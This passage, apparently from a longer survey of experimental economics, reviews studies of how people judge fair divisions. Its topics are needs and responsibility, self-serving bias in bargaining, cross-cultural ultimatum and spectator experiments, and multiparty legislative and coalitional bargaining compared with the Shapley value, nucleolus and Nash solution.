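They also tested whether people would answer two problems about needs the same way if the possible payoffs were identical. In the new problem, Jones needs vitamin F, found only in grapefruit, but can use it only together with some vitamin G, found only in avocados. Smith needs only vitamin G. The possible pairs of payoffs are the same as in the original needs problem. Yet only 37% of the 110 respondents chose 800 each, compared with 82% in the original problem, and 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, compared with 2%.

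This may be because the unequal outcome in the new problem looks like an equal split. Jones and Smith now compete only for avocados, and giving them six each produces 1,200 and 600, and no other division has a higher total. In the original problem they competed for grapefruit, and six each gave 600 and 900, which nobody chose. So respondents seem to have cared about how the fruit was divided as well as about the payoffs, and a formula based only on utilities can't take the division of the fruit into account.

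### How much did the questionnaire shape the answers?

The results for the original needs problem hardly changed when professional economists and graduate students in Israel and the United States answered it. It also mattered little whether respondents said how they would divide the fruit or how Jones and Smith would divide it if both wanted to be just. Another 44 economists and graduate students had several weeks to think about the beliefs problem, and more than half still chose eight grapefruit for Jones.

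Some features of the questionnaire may have exaggerated the differences, however. The answer sheet gave the amount of vitamins each person would get, or believe they got, under each division, so equal amounts such as 800 and 800 were easy to spot. The tastes version involved no vitamins, so equal payoffs may have been less obvious there. The list of answers also changed. In the first tastes problem, 24% chose to give Jones nine grapefruit, but that option wasn't listed when Smith's number fell to 20, so anyone who favoured it had to choose something else or write it in.

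When Yaari and Bar-Hillel mistakenly offered unsuitable options in one question, a majority of respondents wrote in a division that wasn't listed. Yaari and Bar-Hillel acknowledge that an examination may have put applicants in the mood to solve a puzzle rather than reflect on justice. They have no evidence that people would divide real goods the same way, but argue that stated intuitions are the right evidence for a theory of justice.

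### Needing more and being to blame for it

Later studies found that judges also consider why somebody needs more. Bauer, Meyer and colleagues review this research in *Need, Equity, and Accountability* (2020) and conclude that people combine several principles and weigh them differently in different contexts. Citing Erik Schokkaert and others, they note that people's opinions often conflict with theorists' standard norms. In a 2001 survey, James Konow found that people balanced support for need against efficiency and personal responsibility. In Wulf Gaertner and Lars Schwettmann's 2007 questionnaires, respondents often decided against a needy person when a more efficient option was available, but whether the person was responsible for a handicap made little difference. In a 2012 study by Schwettmann, however, responsibility weakened support for need and efficiency didn't.

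Bauer and colleagues asked 200 German adults to divide firewood between two people, A and B. Participants could enter any division instead of choosing from a list. In some cases A and B had chopped equal amounts, but A needed a warmer home. In the others they had the same need, but A had chopped less. A metabolic disease always caused the difference, and A either was born with it or had developed it by smoking heavily against a doctor's advice.

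| | A's share of the wood chopped | A's share of the total need | A gets, if born with the disease | A gets, if the disease came from smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needs more | 50% | 60% to 86% | 58% | 53% |
| A chopped less | 14% to 40% | 50% | 46% | 39% |

(The last two columns are averages over five cases.)

Respondents partly allowed for A's needs and made A bear part of the loss from chopping less. Smoking lowered A's share by about five percentage points in the first row and seven in the second.

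If payoffs are measured in logs and the fallback is nothing, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gain solutions all give A half the wood in every case. If the fallback is the wood each person chopped, there is nothing left to bargain over, and A gets what A chopped. When A had chopped less, the answers fell between these two results. When A needed more, both fallbacks lead to a 50% share for A, but respondents gave A more. The formulas could account for need if payoffs were measured in warmth instead, but they would still treat the smoker and the person born ill the same, because both are equally cold.

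People responded only weakly to A's share of the total need. As that share rose from 60% to 86%, A's estimated share of the wood rose only from 56% to 59% if A was born ill, and fell from 54% to 52% if A had smoked. However, the wood also became less scarce. When A's share of the need was 86%, the two people needed 700 logs between them and had 2,000, so there was little reason to correct for need. Bauer and colleagues excluded 203 people who failed the comprehension questions, so the results describe the more attentive half of those who started.

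Bauer and Romann, in *Equal Deeds, Different Needs*, repeated the part about need with 400 Germans and again found that the needier person got more than half, but a smaller share if they were responsible for their need. According to a summary on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, impartial judges give most weight to needs for survival, followed by decency, belonging and autonomy.

### When the judge has a side

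People with a stake in a dispute tend to form opinions about fairness that favour them. In an experiment by Messick and Sentis (1979), described in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours, and participants said how much the second person should get. Those who imagined having worked ten hours said $35.24 on average, and those who imagined having worked seven said $30.29. Proportional pay would be $35.71, so people favoured nearly proportional pay when it benefited them and moved towards equal pay when it didn't.

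In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues studied how such opinions affect bargaining. Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describes the design. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident, and both players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. Before negotiating, they guessed what a judge had awarded and said what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Each five-minute round without a settlement cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Every $10,000 in the game was worth one real dollar.

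An earlier experiment had found that pairs with more strongly opposed views settled less often, but the reason may have been that stubborn people both hold extreme views and refuse to settle. The 1995 experiment therefore varied when the players learned their roles. Half learned them before reading the testimony. The others read it, made their guesses and judged what was fair before learning their roles, so they had no side when they made these judgments.

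Pairs who knew their roles from the start more often failed to settle. Autor notes that when pairs learned their roles no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for how far apart the two sides' perceptions were, as we would expect if biased perceptions caused the failures. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

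*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. This may be why the Viennese quiz winners and losers disagreed so little about the fair share. They had one plain fact to interpret, while the litigants had 27 pages containing arguments for both sides.

The 1997 experiment used the same lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students. The plaintiff's guess of the judge's award was on average $6,562 higher than the defendant's in pairs that settled, and $41,800 higher in pairs that didn't. In 23 of the pairs, the students had first read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and had to list the weaknesses in theirs. Only one of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. Listing the weaknesses probably mattered more than the warning, since Babcock and colleagues had found earlier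 that only telling people about the bias changed nothing. People expected the bias in their opponent but thought they were immune to it themselves.

This remedy may work better for predictions than for opinions about fairness. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, randomly assigned 468 American law students to represent one side of a personal injury case. Prompts of this kind reduced bias in the students' predictions of the court's decision, but bias in their assessments of a fair settlement persisted. Unlike predictions, opinions about what a client deserves can't be checked against a correct answer.

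Practising lawyers also lean towards their own side when they predict the outcome of their cases, but Spamann (2024) notes that they may have chosen that side because they believed in it.

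## Does the sense of a fair division differ between cultures?

Nearly all the bargainers and judges so far lived in rich countries, and most were students. Navarro and Veszteg's hen farmers behaved similarly in Paris and Tokyo, but both cities are capitals of rich countries, so comparing them is a narrow test. Researchers making broader comparisons have mostly used ultimatum games, played within many different societies, and spectator experiments, in which people in many countries decide how two strangers should share a bonus.

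### What an ultimatum game measures

In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The game measures how much proposers offer and the smallest share responders will accept. Researchers can infer that minimum from refusals of actual offers, or they can use what economists call the strategy method, in which responders commit in advance to an answer for every possible offer.

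If people cared only about their own money, responders would take any positive amount and proposers would offer the smallest coin. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula for disliking inequality, a responder accepts a share $s$ below one half only if $s - \alpha(1-2s) \geq 0$, which means

$$s \geq \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

Someone who rejects an offer of 20% must have an α, the utility lost for each dollar of being behind, above one third. Offers are harder to interpret because they may be purely strategic.

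The game measures how much inequality people will tolerate, but neither number shows which bargaining solution they prefer. Without fallbacks, every rule except the utilitarian sum prescribes 50/50, so an average offer of 40% is equally far from all of them. The shortfall may also only reflect the advantage of moving first.

### Four cities

In 1991 Alvin Roth, Vesna Prasnikar, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Shmuel Zamir compared students in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Some played ten rounds of the ultimatum game with changing partners. Others played a market game in which up to nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept or refuse only the highest.

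Competition should push the market offers up to almost the whole sum. If the best offer so far is 60 out of 100, a rival gains by offering 61 and keeping 39. Even someone who hates inequality has little reason to hold back, because another proposer will make the unequal deal anyway. Offers did rise this way in all four cities, and within a few rounds the responder was getting nearly everything.

The ultimatum offers did differ between cities. By the last round, the most common offer was still half the sum in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but 40% in Jerusalem and between 40% and 45% in Tokyo. Responders in the cities with lower offers didn't refuse more often. Roth and colleagues inferred that the cities differed in what people regarded as a reasonable offer, not in how aggressively they bargained.

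The market game was a control. The reasoning was that if the translation, the currency or the experimenter had caused the differences in offers, the markets should have differed too. This control is weaker than it seems, because competition pushes everybody towards the same extreme and could easily hide a small effect of wording.

Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, fitted the same data with a model in which players care about their own payoff and the other player's. They found that responders in all four countries on average put a negative value on the proposer's earnings. For example, a responder offered $20 out of $100 will refuse if each dollar the proposer keeps bothers them more than losing 25 cents would.

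### Fifteen small-scale societies

The students in the four cities had a lot in common. In the 1990s, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found a much larger difference between students in Los Angeles and the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon. The Machiguenga offered 26% of the sum on average, compared with 48% for the students, and almost never refused an offer. Henrich reported that Machiguenga responders seemed to think they had been unlucky not to be chosen as proposers.

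Henrich and a group of field researchers then took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, usually with about a day's wage or more at stake. The first results appeared in 2001 in *In Search of Homo Economicus*. The prediction that everyone cares only about their own money failed in every society, but in different ways. Average offers ran from the Machiguenga's 26% to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian village of whale hunters. These are some of the others:

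| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Ache (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The Tsimane and the Gnau made similar offers, but the Tsimane accepted every offer and the Gnau refused two in five. So responders differed in how willing they were to refuse at least as much as proposers differed in how generous they were.

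Some Au and Gnau responders also refused offers of more than half. A dislike of inequality can't plausibly explain this. A responder offered $60 out of $100 is $20 ahead, and would have to mind each dollar of being ahead more than three times as much as losing a dollar to prefer getting nothing. The researchers attribute the refusals to a custom in much of Melanesia, where accepting a large unrequested gift puts you in debt to the giver, who can choose when and how you repay it. In Lamalera, the high offers fit the way whalers live, since a crew has to cooperate to catch a whale and then divides it by detailed rules.

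Two features of the societies accounted for about two thirds of the variation in average offers: how much a group gained from cooperating in production, and how much its people relied on buying and selling (market integration). Offers tended to be higher where either was greater. Individual characteristics such as age or wealth explained little.

### Translation, sample size and markets

*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005), the full report, appeared with critics' commentaries, and anthropologists and psychologists have continued to argue about the project.

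One objection is that people in different places were not playing the same game. The instructions had to work in many languages and for people who had never taken part in an experiment, and the researchers often knew the villagers well. When the Orma of Kenya played a related game that involved paying into a common pot, they recognised it as *harambee*, the custom of collecting money for projects such as schools, and gave generously. Henrich's group see such associations as the way culture affects behaviour. But then the results may depend on which custom the game resembles, and a slightly different description could bring a different custom to mind.

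The samples were also small. One refusal in 21 offers is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 24%, and the rate depends on which offers people happened to make. Most societies contributed only a few settlements, which may not represent the rest. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace tested this in 2011 with another common-pot game in 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. Contributions varied about as much between these villages as they had between whole societies in earlier studies. This wasn't an ultimatum game, but the result makes it risky to attribute a difference between two villages to culture.

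Market integration was the most contested part. In the first study, the researchers ranked the societies on it by their own judgment. Societies with more trade also tend to be larger, with more schooling and more dealings with the state, and a sample of 15 societies is too small to separate these influences. People who traded more than their neighbours also didn't behave noticeably differently from them, which fits the theory poorly, though a norm could spread through a whole group regardless of who does the trading.

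A follow-up study, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010), used more uniform procedures in 15 populations. Instead of ranking societies by market integration, it measured the percentage of calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. Offers again rose with market integration. The estimates imply that the ultimatum offer would be roughly 20 percentage points higher in a fully market-dependent society with a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity, than in a subsistence society without one. People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers.

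This makes the correlation more credible but doesn't show what causes it. Regular trade with strangers may teach people to treat them fairly, or groups with such norms may find it easier to trade. Bought calories are also only a rough measure of trade with strangers, since people can buy food from relatives.

### Pooling the ordinary experiments

Behaviour varies much less among the kinds of participants researchers usually study. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, somewhat less when the sum was larger, and responders refused 16% of offers.

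Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders' behaviour differed between regions of the world, but proposers' didn't. With one exception, the differences weren't related to the cultural traits by which Geert Hofstede and Ronald Inglehart classify countries. The finding on proposers seems to conflict with the 1991 study, where offers differed between cities, but grouping countries into regions can hide a gap like the one between Pittsburgh and Jerusalem. Offers were also higher when participants were inexperienced or when responders used the strategy method. Because these conditions vary between laboratories, their effects can obscure cultural differences or be mistaken for them.

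### Sixty-five thousand spectators

An ultimatum game can't show whether people accept inequality when there is a reason for it, because the money comes from the experimenter and nobody has a better claim to it. In *Fairness Across the World* (2025, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026), Almås, Cappelen and colleagues studied such reasons directly with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries.

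Two workers did a job on an online platform, and one of them received a bonus of $6 while the other got none. Each participant, as a spectator with nothing at stake, could leave this as it was, reduce the gap or remove it, and the decision applied to a real pair of workers. Participants saw one of three versions, chosen at random. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports the options and the averages from the 2025 working paper:

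| Version | Who gets the bonus | Possible divisions | Average inequality left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | winner of a lottery | $6/$0, $4.50/$1.50, $3/$3 | 0.366 |
| Merit | more productive worker | $6/$0, $4.50/$1.50, $3/$3 | 0.678 |
| Costly redistribution | winner of a lottery | $6/$0, $3.60/$1.20, $2/$2 | 0.417 |

(The last column is the Gini index, which for two people is the gap between them divided by their total. The three divisions in each row score 1, 0.5 and 0.)

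The first two versions offer the same payoffs, so a rule that depends only on payoffs has to choose the same division in both. But spectators left almost twice as much inequality when the winner had done better work. The bargaining formulas leave out who did better work, just as they leave out Yaari and Bar-Hillel's needs and tastes.

The cost of redistribution had only about a sixth of the effect of merit, raising average inequality by 0.05. Equalising in the third version takes $4 from one worker to give the other $2, so the utilitarian rule would leave the first worker with all $6. The small effect of cost fits the contract experiments, where most pairs also kept equality at a price of two to one. The spectators faced only this one price, so we don't know whether a higher one would have had a larger effect.

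Countries differ widely, mostly over whether luck justifies inequality. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norwegians left the least inequality of any country and Chinese participants the most. Norwegians usually shared a lottery win, while Chinese participants often let the winner keep everything. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. The meritocratic view, that performance justifies inequality but luck doesn't, was most common in richer, more equal and more individualistic democracies. People outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted more inequality from luck and less from merit than people inside it.

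Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers cannot tell whether a particular person is a meritocrat. They estimate the share of each type in each country by comparing groups that saw different versions. The share who equalise even in the merit version count as egalitarians, the share who accept inequality even in the luck version count as libertarians, and the rest count as meritocrats. A spectator who left a lottery win alone might have thought it fair, or might have felt that strangers' money was none of their business. Bertil Tungodden, one of the study's four economists, told Science Norway that "luck" may also mean different things, since people in some cultures believe nothing happens by chance.

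### Children, markets and business students

The gap between Norway and China appears in more than one task. In *Acceptance of Inequality Between Children*, Cappelen, Falch and colleagues had adults in Shanghai and Norway decide whether to redistribute money between two children who had done the same task. Urban (2025), in *Fair or Unfair?*, reports that more than 6,000 adults took part and that Norwegians were far more inclined to equalise. In both places, people accepted less inequality between children than between adults, and more between older children than between younger ones.

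The same was true when inequality arose from the market. In *Market luck*, Yusof and Sartor (2025) ran experiments in the United States, France and China on how people respond when workers' skills happen to be worth different amounts. The effects were in the same direction in all three countries but differed in size. Yusof and Sartor suggest that their results help explain why demand for redistribution has stayed weak while inequality has risen.

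Differences within a country can be as important as those between countries. In an earlier experiment, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans and Norwegians differed in what they considered fair but not in the importance they gave to efficiency. Among American MBA students, however, making redistribution costly raised the inequality they left in place by 0.20 on the Gini scale, roughly ten times the effect in samples of ordinary Americans. A company and its customers may therefore disagree about whether a larger total justifies a less equal division, even if they come from the same city.

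Some economists argue that countries differ less than their averages suggest, because most people almost everywhere hold fairly similar egalitarian views and the differences come mainly from inegalitarian minorities. This may be true of many countries, but it's hard to reconcile with the majorities in China and India who would let a lottery winner keep all the gains.

### What travels

The best-supported finding across cultures is that people with money to divide rarely try to keep nearly all of it. Even the Machiguenga offered about a quarter, and the pooled average was 40%. Dislike of very unequal splits therefore seems widespread, although its strength varies a lot. The Tsimane accepted every low offer, and many spectators chose not to change a division that gave one person $6 and the other nothing. However, a proposer who keeps everything creates the inequality, whereas these spectators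 only declined to undo it.

In most of the world, people also care more about where an inequality came from than about how much it costs to remove, but how much the source matters varies by country. People in Norway and Canada accept a large gap if it reflects merit, but merit makes less difference in many poorer countries. Most Norwegians would share a lottery win, while most people in China think the winner should keep it. Any single rule for weighing merit and luck would therefore seem unfair to many people in some countries. An equal split avoids that dispute only when nobody has a better claim to the money.

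## What changes when more than two parties bargain?

A bargainer who faces one other person can always block a deal by refusing it. In a larger group, a single member can do this only if everyone has to agree. If a majority can decide, three of five members can share everything and leave the other two with nothing.

Subgroups can also have fallbacks of their own. In a trio whose members would each earn nothing alone, two might still earn $800 by performing as a duo. This can't happen with two parties, because the only smaller group is one person alone.

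### A majority dividing a fixed sum

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of majority bargaining in 1989. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and everyone votes on it. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise a new proposer is chosen at random and the process repeats, sometimes with a smaller sum because of the delay.

Agranov (2020), in *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, gives the usual solution for $n$ members when a proposal needs $q$ votes. It assumes that members care only about their own share and behave the same way in every round. Let δ be the fraction of the sum that survives a failed round. Someone who votes a proposal down can expect an average share of δ/n later, and will therefore accept that much now. The proposer buys $q-1$ votes at this price and keeps

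$$1-(q-1)\frac{\delta}{n}.$$

Suppose five members decide by majority and delay does not reduce the amount they divide. Each expects 20% from a new round, so the proposer gives two members 20% each, keeps 60%, and gives the other two nothing. This result is consistent with the expected 20%, because a member gets 60% as the proposer one time in five and 20% as one of the two chosen members two times in five, for an average of 12% + 8% = 20%.

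Under unanimity, the proposer has to offer 20% to each of the other four members, which produces an equal split instead of the 60/20/20/0/0 predicted under majority rule. These predictions depend on members behaving the same way in every round. If members can reward or punish each other for what they did in earlier rounds, almost any division can be an equilibrium when the group is large enough and the loss from delay is small enough.

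### What proposers really keep

Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested the model with groups of five students in Pittsburgh, who bargained over $25 up to 15 times. The sum shrank by a fifth whenever a proposal failed. In half of the groups, members voted on each proposal immediately. In the others, another member could first propose an amendment. The figures below are from the 2002 draft of the paper.

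| | Immediate vote | Amendments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted shares (proposer, each of two partners) | $17, $4 | $13, $6 |
| Proposer's average share when a proposal passed | $8.30 | $6.21 |
| Next highest average share | $6.62 | $5.47 |
| Late proposals giving two members $2 or less between them | 65% | 4% |
| Late proposals giving every member at least $4 | 29% | 40% |

("Late" means the last five of the 15 divisions.)

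With an immediate vote, students learned to exclude two members, as the model predicts, but they shared the money with their partners much more equally than it predicts, mainly because members rejected low offers. They rejected all 66 first-round offers below $4 and accepted 113 of the 118 offers of $5 or more, where $5 is an equal share of the $25. Members voted mainly according to their own share, insisting on something like a fair one, and whether two others got nothing made no significant difference to their votes.

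In a second experiment, one member of each group, whose identity the others didn't know, followed a computer program that asked for more and more. The program proposed divisions close to the predicted $17, $4 and $4 three times, and neither partner voted for any of them. It also proposed $15, $5 and $5 three times, and this passed every time. No student ever proposed that division, though proposers were asking for $12.05 on average by the end. Each experiment had only a few groups, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

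The pattern holds more widely. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled data from all majority-rule experiments on this game up to 2018. The smallest possible majority was the most common coalition, proposers demanded more than they offered others, and most groups agreed without delay. But after a proposal failed, members retaliated against the proposer and those who had supported it, so a proposer who expects retaliation has a reason to ask for less.

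In *One Bite at the Apple*, Kim (2017) argues that retaliation explains proposers' modest demands under majority rule better than concern about fairness does. Kim changed the rules so that nobody could propose twice. Under unanimity, when delay costs little, theory then predicts that the first proposer gets less than everyone else, because the others can still propose. If proposers took less than predicted under majority rule because they like equality, they shouldn't take more than an equal share when the theory puts them at a disadvantage. Kim concludes that concern about fairness did not drive the demands, and found that members often excluded previous proposers from later coalitions.

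Kim also cites Maria Montero's 2007 theoretical result that proposers should keep even more than the standard model predicts if everyone is fully rational and dislikes inequality as in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. This is probably because members who hate being behind have more to fear from a new round in which they may get nothing, so they accept less now. But Kim's conclusion is about concern for an equal distribution, so it's compatible with voters refusing less than an equal share for themselves.

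### Equality when nobody can tell who is weak

In *How much does a better fallback position buy?*, the equal split was attractive partly because bargainers were unsure what the other side would accept. Groups add another uncertainty, because a proposer has to work out who would vote yes for the smallest share. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) varied how difficult this was for groups of three students at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine.

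The easiest game had only one proposal. If it failed, the proposer and a second member got 5% each and the third got 90%. The proposer therefore needed to offer the second member only a little over 5%.

The two-round game kept the same fallbacks, but now the member with the 90% fallback should accept a smaller share than the other member. If the first proposal failed, the second proposer, whose fallback was 5%, would need one more vote and would win it by making an offer to the first proposer, whose fallback was also 5%. The member with the 90% fallback would get nothing, and should therefore accept almost any offer in the first round. In the three-round game all fallbacks were zero, and in its main version the players knew who would propose next. In each of these games, the first proposer should be able to keep at least 95%.

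The table shows how often accepted first proposals split the money equally, either between two members or among all three, after the students had some practice.

| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 22% | about 25% | 52% |
| Irvine | 13% | about 48% | 81% |

Students at Caltech and Irvine exploited weak partners when they could identify them. In one-round games, Caltech proposers who sought a single partner always chose the weak one and kept 77% on average. In two-round games at Irvine, almost two thirds of offers to a single partner went to the wrong member.

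Agranov and colleagues explain the shift towards equality with a simple model. Suppose a proposer thinks a partner's minimum acceptable share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. An offer of a share $x$ then passes with probability $x$. If the proposer expects nothing when an offer fails, the expected payoff is $x(1-x)$, which is largest when $x$ is one half. A proposer who expects 20% after a failure would offer 40%. So a selfish proposer who is unsure enough will propose an equal split with one partner and leave the third member with nothing.

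Fairness had no detectable influence on votes in the one-round games, but it did influence them in the three-round games at both universities. Given how people voted, proposing a nearly equal split with a weak partner was close to the most profitable choice.

The three-round game changed the fallbacks as well as the number of rounds, which weakens the comparison. When everybody's fallback is zero, the three members look alike, and an equal split is more obvious than when one of them has a fallback of 90%. The two-round game avoids this problem, and in it equality rose sharply at Irvine but hardly at all at Caltech. This suggests that complexity matters mainly for people who can't work through it.

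### Majority against unanimity

According to Agranov's survey, Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg compared majority and unanimity rule in three-person groups in 2013. As the model predicts, majority groups mostly formed coalitions of two, and unanimity groups included everybody. The model also predicts immediate agreement under both rules, but unanimity groups took longer to agree than majority groups.

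Talking before the proposal has opposite effects under majority and unanimity rule. In majority groups of five, members mostly sent private messages about how little they would accept, and proposers got larger shares because the others competed for a place in the coalition. Baranski and Kagel found the same competition in three-person groups. In 29% of the dialogues they classified, proposers asked voters for the lowest offers they would accept. In unanimity groups, members mostly wrote to everyone and discussed fairness and equality. Their agreements became more equal, and delays became rarer.

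Unequal fallbacks make the difference between the rules much larger. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, had 240 students in Bilbao bargain in groups of three over 100 tokens. After each failed proposal, there was a one in three chance that the talks ended and everyone got their fallback.

| Fallbacks | Predicted payoffs, majority | Predicted payoffs, unanimity | First proposals passed, majority | First proposals passed, unanimity |
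|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 77% | 46% |
| 0, 20, 40 | 43, 34, 24 | 13, 33, 53 | 78% | 30% |
| 0, 0, 60 | 38, 38, 25 | 13, 13, 73 | 79% | 38% |

(The predicted payoffs are averages over who gets to propose.)

A high fallback helps a member under unanimity because the others must offer more to get that member's vote, but under majority rule they can leave that member out and offer less to someone else. With fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60, the two weak members should each accept 25 tokens, while the strong one should accept no less than 37. The weak members therefore choose each other as partners, and the strong member gets something only when proposing. In some cases a majority can even pass a deal that leaves its own members worse off than a breakdown would, because each fears being excluded from a later coalition.

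The results partly agreed with the theory. Under unanimity, the member with the highest fallback got the best offers and earned the most. Under majority rule, others included that member less often, but that member earned significantly less only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60. Proposals close to the predicted ones often failed under both rules, and some members rejected offers that were clearly better for them than continuing.

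The passage rates show how much harder unanimity is to reach. More than half of first proposals failed even when all three fallbacks were the same, and a larger share failed when the fallbacks differed. Breakdowns in two-party bargaining also often came from people rejecting offers below what they thought they deserved. There are more chances for this when any of three people can refuse.

### When subgroups have something to offer

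In these games a subgroup's power comes from its votes, but in other situations it comes from what the subgroup could produce without the rest. Game theorists describe such a situation by listing what every possible subgroup, or coalition, could earn on its own. They have two well-known rules for dividing what the whole group earns together.

The Shapley value pays each person their average contribution. If the members join one at a time, a person's contribution is the amount by which their arrival raises what the group can earn. The Shapley value averages this amount over every possible order of arrival.

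The nucleolus is based on complaints. For any division, a coalition's surplus is what its members receive together minus what they could earn on their own. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest of these surpluses as large as possible, so that the group with the strongest reason to leave has as little reason as possible. (If there is a tie, the same test applies to the next smallest surplus.)

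*Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) compared both rules with the deals that 144 students in Zurich reached. Groups of three had five minutes to agree on a deal in a shared chat. All three players together earned 100 points, player A and either of the others earned Y points, and no other combination earned anything, so A was indispensable. Students who had done better on an earlier task were more likely to get A's role.

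A adds nothing if A arrives first, Y if second, and 100 if last. Each happens in two of the six possible orders, so A's Shapley value is (100 + Y)/3. When Y is 90, the nucleolus gives A 90 points and the others five each. A and either partner then have 95 together, five more than they could earn without the third player, and each partner has five more than they could earn alone.

| Y | Shapley value for A | Nucleolus for A | A's actual average |
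|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 33 | 34 |
| 30 | 43 | 33 | 35 |
| 90 | 63 | 90 | 41 |

An equal split was the most common agreement in every version. A sometimes got a large payoff, but only in deals that excluded one of the others. Lu and Stancsics conclude that the nucleolus predicts the pattern correctly, because A's share rose only when Y was 90. But A's average share when Y was 90 was much closer to the Shapley value than to the nucleolus, and closer still to an equal split. They acknowledge that with so many equal splits they might have missed the small rise that the Shapley value predicts as Y goes from 10 to 30.

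In a fourth version, two players could earn the 100 points without the third, who contributed nothing. Both rules give the third player zero, but that player received 20 points on average.

The results of a 1977 experiment by Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth fitted the Shapley value much better. One player was again indispensable, but adding a third player to a pair earned nothing extra, so players had less reason to include everyone. They also communicated less freely than in Zurich, and Murnighan and Roth found that more communication lowered the indispensable player's share.

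### What outside observers give the members

Bargainers may include an unneeded player out of kindness, or because excluding someone in a shared chat is awkward. De Clippel and Rozen (2022), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, removed the awkwardness by asking people with no stake to divide the money. Their working paper describes three versions. In one, three recipients earned objects in a quiz, and combinations of them were worth money. In another, the recipients got the same objects at random. The third was hypothetical and involved three musicians.

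In one of the musicians' problems, the trio earns $900. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, musicians 1 and 3 could earn $600, and musicians 2 and 3 could earn $400. Nobody can perform alone. The Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200, and the nucleolus gives them $500, $300 and $100.

On average, people chose something between an equal split and the Shapley value. In the quiz version, they put a weight of about 37% on the Shapley value and the rest on the equal split. The weight on the Shapley value was nearly the same when the recipients got their objects at random, and about 1.5 times as large in the musicians version. A weight of 37% would give the musicians $337, $300 and $263. This mixture described 93% of the individual observers in the quiz version better than the nucleolus or a third rule from cooperative game theory did.

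Observers also gave money to recipients who added nothing to any group. Applying the 37% weight to the Zurich game with the unneeded player would give that player 21 points out of 100, close to the 20 that bargainers gave. The match may be a coincidence, since an average of 20 can come from many equal splits and some complete exclusions. But it suggests that the bargainers' generosity didn't come only from pressure in the chat.

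De Clippel and Rozen set the amount each person could earn alone to zero, so their results don't show how observers would weigh that amount against what subgroups could earn together.

### The Nash formula with many parties

With more than two parties, the Nash solution maximises the product of everyone's gains. When risk-neutral parties divide a fixed sum, each gets their own fallback plus an equal share of what is left. These are exactly the payoffs predicted for the Bilbao experiment under unanimity, where every member has a veto. With fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60, 40 tokens remain, and each member gets about 13 more than their fallback. The predictions under majority rule are very different, because a strong fallback can then be a disadvantage.

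Using the formula to settle a dispute among many parties therefore gives each of them a veto, including those the others could outvote. That may be a good reason to use it if the aim is to protect minorities. But a majority that could have got more by voting has little reason to accept the result unless it thinks the veto is fair. The experiments give only limited grounds for expecting majorities to think so, since many proposers excluded members when the rules allowed it, and their partners voted for the exclusion.

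The formula also uses only individual fallbacks. In the musicians' problem these are all zero, so Nash gives each musician $300, although observers gave musician 1 more and musician 3 less. Nash also divides equally in Zurich, giving A 33 points whatever Y is. When Y was 90, A's actual average of 41 was closer to the Nash prediction than to the Shapley value or the nucleolus, mostly because so many groups split equally.

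The Nash solution also depends on how many parties are counted. If a landlord and a tenants' association divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree, it gives each $50. If the tenants bargain as two associations, the landlord gets $33 and the tenants get $67 between them, though nothing else about the dispute has changed. Nash's axioms don't determine who counts as a separate party, so somebody has to decide that first.

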